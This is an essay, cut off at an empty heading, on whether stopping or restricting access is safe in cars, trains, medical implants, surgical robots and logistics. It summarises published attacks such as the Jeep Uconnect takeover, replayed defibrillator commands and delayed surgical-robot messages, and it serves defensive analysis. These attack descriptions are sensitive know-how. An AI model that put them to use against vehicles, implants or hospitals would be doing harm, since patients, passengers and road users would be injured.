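Factory engineers usually treat standstill as a safe state. When a forklift's safety controller cuts the motor and applies the brakes, the people and trucks nearby are moving at about walking pace and can go round it, so the main consequence is a late delivery.

A car that stops in a motorway lane creates a hazard. Suppose the next driver is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), takes 1.5 seconds to react and can brake at 6 m/s². That driver needs 120 metres to stop. If a bend hides the stationary car until it is 80 metres away, the driver will hit it at about 22 m/s (79 km/h). A burning train can also trap its passengers in smoke if it stops in a tunnel.

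The disagreement affects how seriously security staff should take attacks on availability. If a vehicle can always stop safely, an attacker who blocks its messages can only cause delays, but if stopping is dangerous, the attacker can injure people without taking control of the steering.

### Fail-safe, fail-operational and the minimal risk condition

A fail-safe machine needs only enough working equipment to stop. On the forklift, this could be a spring that applies the brake whenever the power fails. A fail-operational machine, which keeps working after a fault, needs a backup for whatever failed, such as the steering, the power supply or the computer. This costs more and gives attackers more targets.

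Driverless cars fall between the two, because they have to keep working just long enough to find somewhere to stop. Engineers call the result a minimal risk condition. *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss. A car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might pull onto the hard shoulder and switch on its hazard lights. A slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward laser scanner might halt at once.

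GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises guidance proposed for UN rules on automated driving, which lists four possible end states: stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway, and driving to the nearest parking spot. Vehicle engineers therefore mostly agree with factory engineers that the machine should eventually stop, but they disagree about how far it may drive first. That distance matters a great deal if an intruder might be controlling the vehicle.

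### The Jeep on the motorway

*Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) describes how the two researchers took control of a 2014 Jeep Cherokee through Uconnect, its touch-screen entertainment system. CERT/CC, an American centre that publishes warnings about software flaws, reported that some Uconnect systems accepted connections from the Sprint mobile phone network. From Uconnect, the researchers could send commands to the dashboard, steering, brakes and transmission.

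Hackers demonstrated a remote attack on a Jeep while the journalist Andy Greenberg was driving it on a highway. ITS International's *Hackers remotely control jeep* (2015) reports that they were ten miles away. They tampered with the air conditioning, entertainment system and windscreen wipers, then cut the transmission, and the Jeep slowed to a halt. Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat* reports that they later disabled the brakes and the Jeep ended up in a ditch.

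Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. A year later, the pair attacked the same model again and made it turn sharply at speed by sending false messages that overrode the correct ones on its internal network (Fowler, 2016). This was weaker evidence of danger to other drivers, because their Jeep lacked the software fix, and Engadget's *Jeep hackers return to take over your steering wheel* (2016) described the attack as extremely difficult to carry out in practice.

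The first attack is more relevant to whether stopping is safe, though the second looked more frightening. The first cut the drive, which is roughly what a fail-safe forklift does to protect people, but on a highway this left Greenberg in a slowing car among fast traffic.

### What carmakers must do now

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of approval for new types of vehicle in the European Union and other places that apply it. The United States, where the Jeep demonstration took place, does not apply it. As itemis' *UNECE R155* explains, a manufacturer must have an audited system for finding, assessing and treating security risks, from the vehicle's development through its use by customers. That duty continues after production ends, and a German paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) raises the question of who will keep the vehicles safe if the manufacturer closes.

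The British approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, notes that the regulation's requirements closely match those of ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for security engineering in road vehicles. Analysts using the standard rate an attack's safety, financial, operational and privacy harm separately, on a scale from negligible to severe. This is a form of ranking by losses, and it works well for attacks that stop a vehicle. An attack that immobilises a car in its owner's drive causes operational harm, but the same attack on a motorway can also cause severe safety harm, so analysts have to consider where the car might be when it stops.

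A good rating still doesn't determine what a car should do once it suspects an attack.

### Trains halted by their own safety signal

In late August 2023, someone stopped more than 20 trains near the Polish city of Szczecin by broadcasting the railway's radio-stop signal, which triggers emergency braking on any equipped train that receives it. A railway spokesperson quoted by CFTS, a Ukrainian transport news site, said the trains stopped at about 23:30 and traffic resumed at around 02:00. Further stoppages occurred elsewhere in Poland that weekend. The broadcasts also included the Russian national anthem and a speech by Vladimir Putin.

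The stop signal is a series of three tones at 150.100 MHz, with no encryption or authentication. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher quoted in Security Affairs' *Poland's authorities investigate a hacking attack on country's railways*, said that anyone with $30 of radio equipment could send it. Piotr Konieczny, a Polish security specialist quoted by CISO2CISO, objected to calling the broadcasts hacking. The senders used a safety function rather than disabling one or breaking into a computer, and every train that braked was working correctly.

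Hackaday (2023) reported that the Polish rail authorities saw no major safety risk. That is plausible, because railway signals normally keep a following train out of an occupied stretch of track. Stopping when in doubt is therefore a better rule for trains outside tunnels than for cars, although hard braking can throw standing passengers to the floor.

Authentication would have blocked the false signals, but it could also block a real one, as with the forklift's damaged stop command. For example, if a radio's digital key has expired, a stop signal from a train driver who sees a landslide could be rejected. Accepting an occasional false stop is reasonable on open track, but less so in wartime, when an enemy may want to hold up trains every night.

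### Robotaxis that stopped together

Several driverless taxi fleets came to a halt in 2025 and 2026. These were failures rather than attacks, but they show what can happen when many vehicles respond to trouble by stopping.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote employee whether they may proceed and wait for the answer. In a filing to the California regulator, Waymo (2026) explained that requests rose sharply from about 5 p.m. and staff took longer than usual to answer. The company suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 p.m.

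Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes among the 829 cars it had driving in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that is the number of stops, and one car could stop several times. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. After more than 96% of all the stops, the car drove on by itself, but in at least 63 cases someone had to retrieve it.

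SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes what the stopped cars blocked:

- An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late because a disabled Waymo car was in its way.
- Firefighters at the burning substation had to move a car so that more crews could reach the fire.
- Another car fully blocked a street near a second fire. Ten minutes after a dispatcher called Waymo's hotline for emergency services, a dispatcher was still on hold.
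- Immobilised cars blocked public transit vehicles in seven reported incidents, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late.

The agency found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It thinks the true number was higher, because staff were too busy to record everything. Reports peaked from 6 to 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, so ending the taxi rides did not immediately clear the streets.

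Waymo had reason to be cautious, since a car that wrongly enters a dark intersection can kill someone. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment and had not adapted them to a much larger fleet. Since then, it has added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there need fewer confirmations.

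A temporary stop can also become a lasting one if the vehicle runs out of power while it waits. After fireworks on 4 July 2026, heavy traffic trapped dozens of Waymo cars in San Francisco. According to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*, some ran out of power and needed towing.

The stoppage in Wuhan was more dangerous for passengers. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 cars belonging to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on the city's roads. *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* (City News Service) reports one passenger's account of sitting in the middle of a ring road for nearly two hours while large trucks sped past on both sides. The car's emergency call system repeatedly disconnected him. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid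 to get out into the traffic. Caixin Global (2026) reported minor collisions, and police said nobody was hurt.

Police blamed a "system failure". According to a Chinese commentary, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026), the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, and their minimal-risk strategy made them stop where they were. Baidu has not confirmed this. The service returned to some outer districts of Wuhan in August, but FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) noted in September that the company still had not published the cause or its remedies.

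China has since issued a mandatory safety standard for highly automated vehicles, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the standard specifies when and how a vehicle must carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre. According to the Chinese commentary, the version submitted for approval in June required vehicles to cope by themselves when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. If the commentary is right about Wuhan, this fail-operational requirement directly addresses the cause.

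An attacker could try to cause similar stoppages by jamming the mobile network, attacking the operator's servers, or disrupting many cars at once, for example with false satellite-navigation signals. The San Francisco cars could still sense their surroundings, steer and brake, but remote staff couldn't keep up with the requests for help. If, hypothetically, 800 cars send requests at once and staff answer 40 a minute, the last car waits 20 minutes. Waymo declined to tell a city hearing how many remote operators it has per car, so outsiders can't calculate real waiting times.

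The accidents show that losing availability can endanger people outside the vehicles, such as the patient waiting for the ambulance. An analyst who considered only passengers and collisions would miss that harm. The accidents don't show how hard it would be for an attacker to cause such a loss.

### How likely an attack has to be

Whether a vehicle should stop when it suspects an attack depends partly on how likely the suspicion is to be right. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that stopping carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious harm, that continuing during a real attack carries a 1 in 100 chance, and that continuing is harmless if there is no attack. If p is the probability of a real attack, stopping is safer when

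p × 1/100 > 1/100,000

or when p is greater than 0.1%. The vehicle should stop even if the alarm is probably false.

That may describe a quiet street, but on a motorway, stopping in the lane might carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious harm, which would raise the threshold to 10%. If one journey in a million involves an attack, and the detector catches 99% of attacks but gives a false alarm on one journey in 10,000, about 1% of its alarms are real. That is between the two thresholds, so a car should stop on the quiet street but not in the motorway lane.

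It can also pull over. Suppose that driving to the hard shoulder during an attack carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious harm, because the intruder has less time to act, and that stopping there carries a 1 in 100,000 chance. With a 1% probability of attack, the choices on the motorway are:

| Response | Chance of serious harm |
|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | 1 in 1,000 |
| Continue the journey | 1 in 10,000 |
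| Pull onto the hard shoulder and stop | 1 in 50,000 |

When an intruder has broken into a car's computer systems, pulling over is by far the best choice. That is a strong reason to pay for a second steering and braking system that an intruder can't reach. If the intruder already controls the steering, the car may have to stop in its lane.

The calculation partly answers Ladkin's objection to assigning a probability to an attack, because engineers need to know only whether that probability is above or below the threshold. But if every alarm makes a car stop, attackers can block a road by triggering alarms, much as they could halt the warehouse with false stop commands. Many cars stopping together can also do more harm than the same number stopping separately, since 100 stopped cars can close a route where one would only slow traffic.

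### Remote stops as safeguard and target

A company that discovers a dangerous fault in its robotaxis needs a way to take them all off the road. Police may want the same power over a car that is stolen or doesn't respond correctly to their instructions. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that California regulators banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways in November 2026 after several incidents, including a car trying to drive past a rolling police roadblock.

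Companies can already stop vehicles remotely. General Motors introduced a service on its 2009 models that lets its staff gradually slow a stolen car at the request of police who can see it. Waymo did this across its fleet during the San Francisco power cut, when it directed its cars to pull over and park. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that the company can now also send instructions directly to its vehicles in a regional outage, so that they can cross dark intersections without asking for help.

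These powers can prevent injuries, but an intruder who gains them can stop every vehicle at once. On the Polish railway, anyone with a radio could stop trains. A robotaxi company can restrict the power to a few employees, but an intruder might then need only one stolen login to deliberately cause a stoppage like the one in Wuhan.

A remote stop command can be less dangerous if the employee orders the car to stop at the next suitable place and the car chooses that place with its own sensors. An intruder could then end journeys but couldn't choose to leave a car in a tunnel or across the entrance to a fire station. As with the forklift, a stop button inside the car should work without a login.

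A company could also limit the rate of remote stops. If it had 1,000 cars and the system accepted 20 stop commands a minute, an intruder with five minutes of access could stop 100 of them. But the company would need 50 minutes to stop the whole fleet, which is too long if a faulty update has disabled the brakes' safety checks. The company could let two senior employees, using separate devices, lift the limit together. This would add a short delay in a real emergency, but it would make a single stolen login much less useful.

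### Evidence that would settle the choice

Engineers would need to know how often stopping leads to serious harm in different places. The 1,593 San Francisco stops are too few to establish a rate as low as 1 in 100,000. Even if none had caused serious harm, the 3/N rule would only put the risk below about 1 in 530, and nobody has published what happened to the patient whose ambulance was late. Supporting a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 stops without serious harm, sorted by type of road.

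Much of the useful data is confidential. San Francisco has asked the regulator to release the location and duration of each stop, which would show how many were near fire stations or on bus routes. Waymo argues that only an expert review of each stop can determine whether the car needed help. This supports reviewing the stops together with the city, as San Francisco proposes, but it is a weak argument for withholding the data.

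New international rules may not fill the gap. In June 2026, a UN forum approved the text of a regulation for fully driverless vehicles, which will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating parties object within six months of 30 July (United Nations, 2026). While negotiators were still drafting it, SAE International, an engineers' association, pointed out that the text did not require a report when a vehicle stopped successfully but in an unsafe place, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Under such a rule, a car that stopped in the middle of a ring road could count as a success.

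On a closed track, engineers could cut a car's connection, falsify one sensor or take over its main computer, and record how often it still reached the shoulder. They could measure how many alarms were false during ordinary driving. Operators and emergency services could rehearse the loss of a whole fleet's connection and time how long it took to clear a route for an ambulance. If cars under attack nearly always reached the shoulder, manufacturers could hardly justify a design that stops in the lane. If they often failed, stopping at once would be the better rule on slow streets, and the cars might have to stay off motorways until they improved.

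## Whether restricting access protects or endangers patients

Restricting access to a heart implant can protect a patient from attackers, but it can also keep doctors out in an emergency. An implantable defibrillator monitors the heart and gives it a shock when the rhythm becomes dangerous. Before an emergency operation, doctors have to turn the shocks off so that the implant doesn't fire by mistake. They do this by radio, using an external device called a programmer. If the implant accepts commands only from programmers that hold a secret key, doctors can't turn off the shocks for an unconscious patient in a city where nobody has that key.

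Supporters of strict authentication reply that the same command can kill if an attacker sends it to a patient who needs the shocks. The triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability doesn't settle the matter, because the ITU's definition of availability covers only authorised users, and a doctor without the key isn't one. The patient could therefore die because the device locked the doctor out, even though none of the three goals had failed.

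### The experiment on a defibrillator

Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues (2008), in *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators*, showed what an attacker could do to a device that did not restrict access. They tested a Medtronic defibrillator, introduced in the United States in 2003, in a laboratory rather than in a patient. Their equipment included an oscilloscope, free software and a software radio, which uses an ordinary computer for most of its signal processing. One of their best antennas came from a pacemaker removed from a patient.

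The implant and its programmer did not encrypt their messages. By listening, the researchers could read the patient's name, date of birth, medical history and live heart signal (they used invented patient data). By recording the programmer's commands and replaying them, they could also:

- change the patient's name and the clock on the implant;
- turn off its treatments, so that it would not respond to a dangerous rhythm;
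- make it deliver a shock of about one joule, which doctors use to start a life-threatening rhythm on purpose and check that the implant stops it.

The attacks were not very reliable. At least 3 of 30 attempts to trigger the shock succeeded. The researchers worked from a few centimetres away and did not try to increase the range. They thought an attacker might drain the battery by keeping the radio busy, but did not measure this.

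The shock worked even when the implant's treatments were off, so the implant would not have corrected the rhythm it had caused. The programmer's software had safeguards against this combination, but a replayed command bypassed them. Halperin and colleagues recommended that the implant itself block the test shock unless its treatments are on. This would limit what a command can do, whoever sends it, without getting in an emergency doctor's way.

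They also built three prototype defences that ran on energy from the incoming radio signal. If the defences had used the implant's battery, an attacker could have drained it with repeated login attempts, and replacing it requires surgery.

- A buzzer warns the patient when someone contacts the implant. The researchers could hear it from a metre away through a centimetre of bacon, which stood in for human tissue. It doesn't delay a doctor, but it doesn't stop an attacker either.
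- An authentication chip checks that the programmer is genuine. Each implant has an identity I and a key K = f(M, I), where M is a master key stored in every programmer and f is a function that outsiders can't predict. The implant sends I and a random number, the programmer encrypts the number with K, and the implant checks the answer.
- A third device sends a fresh key through the patient's body as sound. The transmission takes 0.4 seconds. The patient can feel it, and in the tests a microphone picked it up clearly only when it touched the skin.

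With the authentication chip, an ambulance crew could use any genuine programmer without phoning the patient's clinic. But an attacker who extracted the master key from one stolen programmer could get into every implant. Halperin and colleagues acknowledged that they had not solved this problem.

### Eight ways to let a doctor in

Denning, Borning and colleagues (2010), in *Patients, Pacemakers, and Implantable Defibrillators*, asked patients with heart implants about eight possible systems, using mock-ups. They reported on 13 patients from one Boston clinic, 11 of whom gave usable ratings:

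| System | How an emergency doctor gets access | How it can fail | Liked | Disliked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracelet engraved with a password | Reads the password | The bracelet is lost or damaged | 0 | 3 |
| Visible tattoo of a barcode | Scans it | An injury damages the tattoo | 1 | 6 |
| Tattoo visible under ultraviolet light | Finds and scans it | Staff don't know to look, or have no lamp | 2 | 3 |
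| Electronic wristband that blocks strangers | Removes it | The patient forgets to wear or charge it | 0 | 4 |
| Wristband that also calls for help | Removes it | As above | 5 | 3 |
| Wristband with extras the patient chooses | Removes it | As above | 0 | 4 |
| Implant that detects an emergency | Waits for it to unlock | It misses the emergency, or unlocks without one | 3 | 2 |
| Device that staff hold against the patient | Touches the patient with it | The hospital doesn't have one | 3 | 0 |

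The bracelet and the tattoos fail closed, so the implant stays locked if the password is missing. The wristbands fail open, so losing one gives everybody access to the implant. An attacker could also pull a wristband off, but Denning and colleagues did not try to protect patients from someone who has prolonged physical control of them and could hurt them in other ways.

The patients had reasons for their preferences that a technical comparison would miss. One Jewish patient associated a tattoo on the arm with concentration camps. Others did not want to wear something that would reveal their condition or keep reminding them of it. The wristband that called for help was much more popular than the other two, which suggests that patients will accept a security device more readily if it also protects their health.

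Ten of the 12 patients who gave a clear answer were not worried that someone might change their settings without permission, and 7 of 10 were not worried that emergency staff would be locked out. Yet 7 of 9 wanted better security for future implants. These numbers are only a rough guide because there were so few patients and their average age was 68. A choice of three systems would have given 9 of 11 patients at least one they liked, but emergency staff might then lose time working out which one a patient had.

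### Jamming the radio from outside

Stronger access controls in new implants don't protect patients who already have older ones. *They Can Hear Your Heartbeats* (Gollakota, Hassanieh and colleagues, 2011) describes an external "shield" that a patient could wear as a necklace. The shield jams the implant's transmissions so that only the shield can read them, and also jams unauthorised commands. Authorised programmers communicate with the shield over an encrypted link, and it relays their messages to the implant.

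The shield has to hear the implant while it is jamming it. One antenna sends a random jamming signal j, and the shield feeds an "antidote" signal x into its other antenna, which receives

y = Hj + Gx

where H and G describe how each signal changes on its way to the receiver. The shield sets x = −(H/G)j, so that y is zero and only the implant's signal remains. The two signals don't cancel elsewhere, because they travel by different paths.

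The researchers tested the shield with two Medtronic implants. An eavesdropper 20 cm away got nearly half the bits wrong, which is no better than guessing, while the shield lost only 0.2% of the implant's messages. Without the shield, an implant responded to unauthorised commands from up to 14 metres away. With the shield, neither implant responded even at 20 cm if the attacker's transmitter was no stronger than the shield's. An attacker with 100 times the power could still succeed from less than five metres away with a clear line of sight, though the shield detected the attempt and raised an alarm.

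A doctor gets access by removing the shield or switching it off. According to Secure Medicine (2011), the shield "fails open when off or absent", so a flat battery leaves the patient unprotected but doesn't prevent treatment. It is more worrying that a doctor might not know the necklace is a jammer and so not understand why the programmer won't connect. Patients would also have to wear the shield. MIT News reported that their willingness to do so would probably depend on how serious they considered the threat, and that Dina Katabi, one of the designers, acknowledged there had been no documented attacks.

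### Access by touch

Rostami, Juels and Koushanfar (2013), in *Heart-to-Heart (H2H)*, proposed that an implant accept any programmer touching the patient. The programmer and the implant both record the heartbeat for 15 seconds and compare their readings. The exact time between beats varies unpredictably, and each interval supplies about four random bits, so 15 seconds at 72 beats a minute would give roughly 70 bits.

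The two devices' readings differ in the least significant of the four bits about 8% of the time and in the most significant about 0.9% of the time, so the implant gives more weight to the more reliable bits. Rostami and colleagues calculated that it would wrongly accept about 3 attackers in a billion and wrongly reject 1 genuine programmer in 10,000. They based these rates on recordings from electrodes on the skin, not from implants.

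The method can't work if the patient's heart has stopped producing a usable signal. The implant then allows access from any programmer, because Rostami and colleagues judged that the medical danger in that situation far outweighs the danger of an attack. An attacker who could make the implant register a flat signal would also get in, so the safety of the emergency rule depends on the sensor reading correctly.

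Rushanan, Foo Kune and colleagues point out in *An Evaluation of ECG use in Cryptography for Implantable Medical Devices* that touch-based access also assumes nobody can measure the heartbeat precisely from a distance. Rostami and colleagues got nothing useful from the one video system they tried, which detects the pulse from changes in skin colour. But *On the difficulty of using patient's physiological signals in cryptographic protocols*, by Marin, Argones Rúa and colleagues (2019), reviews successful remote measurements of several body signals and reports serious weaknesses in the design and implementation of Heart-to-Heart. They still thought a better protocol could use such signals safely. *Finger-to-Heart(F2H)* proposes scanning the patient's fingerprint instead, which would fail if the patient's hands were badly burned.

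These weaknesses are problems with particular protocols more than with touch-based access itself. Touch distinguishes a doctor treating an unconscious patient, who is almost always touching them already, from an attacker across the street.

### Attacks on a surgical robot

A surgical robot needs different rules, because no stranger has to take over its controls in an emergency. Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015), in *To Make a Robot Secure*, attacked the Raven II, a research robot with two arms that a surgeon can operate over a network. They divided the attacks into three classes:

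- Intention modification changes, delays or drops the surgeon's commands on the way to the robot.
- Intention manipulation changes the video or touch feedback, so that the surgeon makes a harmful movement in good faith.
- Hijacking makes the robot ignore the surgeon and follow the attacker.

In the experiments, twenty engineering and computer science students used the robot to move three rubber blocks across a pegboard. The researchers reported that delaying messages, mostly by 0.1 to 0.7 seconds, made the task take about five times as long. They published times for three participants, who averaged 46 seconds without a delay and 310 seconds with one, which is nearly seven times as long. With the same type of delay, one of the three took 87 seconds and another took 555.

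The students coped better when the attacker altered their commands. They adapted within about 1.5 seconds even when the robot's arms moved the opposite way, although random combinations of changes made them drop blocks or trigger the emergency stop. A surgeon might adapt as quickly, but 1.5 seconds of wrong movement inside a patient could cut an artery.

Attackers could hijack the surgical robot with a single false message. They could also use its emergency stop to make surgery impossible. The robot halts if a command would move an arm too fast or too far, so they sent such a command whenever someone tried to restart it. Repeatedly stopping a forklift delays a company's work, but a patient with an open wound can't wait long for surgery to resume.

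Bonaci and colleagues recommended that such robots authenticate every message they receive over a public network. To test the overhead, they encrypted the traffic on a separate computer. Memory use rose by about 3,000 kilobytes, and the processor's load did not noticeably increase. They concluded that the robot would remain responsive, but they did not report the added delay in milliseconds, the measure that matters most to a surgeon. They also warned that encrypting the video might slow it too much, in which case the patient would have to give up some privacy. Encryption also does not stop an attacker from delaying traffic, which is the attack with the clearest measured effect.

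*How Safe is That Robot Doing Your Surgery?* noted that when the study came out, surgeons typically worked in the same room as the patient over a wired connection. An attacker would then have had to get into the hospital's own equipment. *Smart Malware that Uses Leaked Control Data of Robotic Applications* (2019) demonstrated malware that tracks the same robot's arm movements and attacks at a critical stage of a hypothetical operation. If the result looked like an accidental fault, staff might never suspect an attack.

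Remote surgery has since moved beyond the laboratory. In June 2025, the surgeon Vipul Patel operated from Florida on a prostate cancer patient in Angola. The following month, researchers led by Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot using a learned model had carried out a main stage of gallbladder removal on eight sets of pig organs without a human controlling its movements. The robot could also take spoken corrections, so it needs a rule for who may give them. The tests measured its surgical skill, not its resistance to attack.

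### Deaths when a hospital's computers stop

The best evidence that cyberattacks harm patients comes from ransomware, which can harm them without affecting an implant or a robot. Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, studied attacks on American hospitals between 2016 and 2021. Their earlier working paper describes 74 attacks that affected 163 hospitals. They linked the attacks to records from Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65.

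They could not simply compare death rates before and during an attack. Patients who are in hospital on any given day tend to be sicker than those who have recently gone home, partly because sicker patients stay longer. The researchers therefore calculated

effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

where A₁ is the death rate among patients who were in an attacked hospital when the attack began, and A₀ is the rate among those whose stay had ended in the previous five weeks. C₁ and C₀ are the same rates at similar hospitals in the same state that were far enough away not to receive the diverted patients. They also adjusted for differences such as age and illness.

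Ransomware attacks on hospitals raised the death rate by 1.27 percentage points, or about 13 extra deaths per 1,000 patients, according to the appendix to the published study. The average rate was about 3.7%. The standard error was 0.44 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4 to 2.1 points. A comparison with hospitals attacked later gave an increase of 1.40 points. These estimates correspond to the 34–38% relative increase in the study's abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026) reproduces.

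Excluding the two largest attacks lowers the main estimate only slightly, to 1.15 points, but the confidence interval then just includes zero. The earlier working paper, whose estimates were somewhat lower, found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. This may be because some patients who died in hospital would otherwise have died soon after leaving, or because the study was too small to detect a rise. SecureWorld (2024) reported an estimate of 42 to 67 deaths among Medicare patients over the six years, but that figure came from the working paper.

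A real effect is still the most plausible explanation. In the working paper, attacks that visibly disrupted care had larger effects, and attacked hospitals lost services that patients urgently need. Imaging revenue fell by 44% in the first week, and 26% fewer patients arrived by ambulance. Neighbouring hospitals took in most of the displaced patients without a detectable rise in deaths.

In June 2024, ransomware disabled Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several London hospitals. A year later, King's College Hospital's NHS trust said that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption, and that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors. That delay would have mattered no matter how well the hospital had protected the patient's data.

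Tightening security can also harm patients. Security Magazine's *Ransomware, Data Breaches Leading to Increase in Fatal Heart Attacks at Hospitals?* describes a study that found higher death rates among heart attack patients in the months and years after a hospital had a data breach. The study attributed the rise to changes the hospitals made to their security, not to the hackers. Slower logins could plausibly delay treatment, and many breaches, such as a lost laptop, wouldn't delay it by themselves. But hospitals that have breaches may differ from others in ways that also affect their patients, so this evidence is weaker than that from the ransomware study.

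### What American regulators require

Since March 2023, section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has set security requirements for new medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. A manufacturer that applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell one must:

- have a plan to find and fix security flaws after the device goes on sale, including a way for outsiders to report them;
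- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure;
- provide updates on a regular schedule, and as soon as possible for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks;
- list the device's software components, including free and commercial ones from other suppliers.

The FDA's guidance for these applications, which it expanded in June 2025 to cover section 524B, adds to the triad. Its security objectives are authenticity (which includes integrity), authorisation, availability, confidentiality, and the ability to update a device securely and promptly.

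The guidance connects these objectives to harm by having manufacturers run two assessments. In the security assessment, they rate how easily someone could exploit a flaw and, as Ladkin recommends, don't estimate the probability of an attack. In the safety assessment, they rate how badly the result could hurt a patient. They have to carry any flaw that could affect treatment over to the safety assessment. They also have to check that security measures don't create new dangers, and this check should reveal whether a lock would keep out emergency doctors. The FDA asks separately how an attack could harm many patients at once.

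Section 524B doesn't specify how an emergency doctor should get access. In 2014 guidance, the FDA said that security controls should not unreasonably hinder access to a device meant for emergencies, but it left manufacturers to decide what counts as unreasonable. Section 524B also does little for implants already in patients, and it regulates devices rather than the hospital record systems that ransomware often disables.

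### What should yield in an emergency

When a patient's life is in danger, confidentiality should be the first security goal to relax, because the patient is harmed far less if a stranger learns the diagnosis than if a doctor has to treat them without knowing it.

Authentication should be relaxed next, but only for someone touching the patient and only for the commands an emergency requires. Doctors already have a simple version of this, since holding a magnet over most defibrillators suspends their shocks until the magnet is removed. This needs no password and works only at close range. Future implants could allow other urgent changes in the same way, with a loud signal to the patient and a record of what changed. The test shock that Halperin and colleagues triggered should stay blocked while the implant's treatments are off, because no emergency calls for it then.

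The case for relaxing access restrictions in an emergency depends on how often each kind of harm occurs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2,000 out of a million implant patients need urgent changes from unfamiliar staff each year, and that a strict lock seriously harms 1 in 100 of them. The lock then harms 20 patients a year, so it is worth having only if it saves more than 20 a year from attackers. If touch-based access really rejected only 1 in 10,000 genuine programmers, it would delay one patient every five years, probably by no more than another 15 seconds. It would also stop most remote attacks, so it would be better than either a strict lock or no lock.

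A surgical robot should keep authenticating commands throughout an emergency, because a forged command can injure the patient immediately. The people in the operating room need a way to disconnect the robot from the network, withdraw the instruments by hand and finish the operation themselves. Similarly, hospital staff need a way to open a patient's record first and justify it afterwards, and paper procedures for when the computers are down.

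Researchers could replace the invented numbers with measurements. None of the implant studies timed an emergency team trying to treat a patient whose device was locked. Hospitals could do this in simulations with staff who had never seen the system. Manufacturers could record how often a genuine programmer fails to connect and whether the patient came to harm. Investigators could check an implant's access records after an unexplained death. Hospitals could also record which tests and treatments were late during a ransomware attack, which would show whether the extra deaths followed from missing scans, missing records or too few staff.

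## Whether genuine-looking data can be trusted in logistics

In logistics, people and machines mostly act on records of goods they can't see. An autonomous forklift, for example, takes a pallet to bay 14 because the warehouse's computer lists an order, a shelf and a waiting truck. If the order is false, the forklift can deliver the goods to a thief even if it brakes correctly for workers along the way.

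On one view, security only has to establish that orders, positions and release codes come from the right party and that nobody has altered them. Auditors and customs officers are then responsible for checking whether a container really holds bananas. On the other view, security must also establish the records' veracity, meaning that they match the physical world, because trucks, cranes and ships move based on them.

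### From order to delivery

A shipment passes through many hands, and at each stage somebody relies on a record that somebody else made:

| Record | What can happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| Customer's order | The warehouse sends goods to a thief's address. |
| Task for the forklift | The forklift fetches the wrong pallet or blocks a route. |
| Carrier's booking | Staff load the goods onto a thief's truck. |
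| Container's declared contents and weight | Customs officers let drugs through, or a crane puts a heavy container too high in a stack. |
| Release code for the container | The port hands it to the wrong driver. |
| Ship's position | The crew steers towards a reef. |
| Delivery receipt | The seller closes the order although nothing arrived. |

A record can be false because of an intruder, a dishonest employee or a mistake. A digital signature can expose a record forged by an intruder who doesn't have the key, but not a false record entered by an authorised employee.

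### Losing the records

In June 2017, NotPetya, a program that destroyed data while posing as ransomware, spread through the shipping company Maersk's computers. Maersk's chairman said staff had to set up 2,500 applications, 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers from scratch, according to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. They did it in ten days, and he thought it would normally have taken six months. Computable, a Belgian technology magazine, describes administrative chaos in the 76 ports where Maersk operated, though not all 76 necessarily closed. Maersk expected to lose between $200 million and $300 million, according to Security Affairs' *Maersk chair revealed its company reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 Servers*.

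Yet Supply Chain Dive reports that Maersk's volume fell by only 20% while it worked essentially without IT. People managed to replace most of the lost records for a while. It helped that NotPetya destroyed data rather than falsifying it, so staff knew at once that they couldn't rely on their computers.

### Using the records to steal

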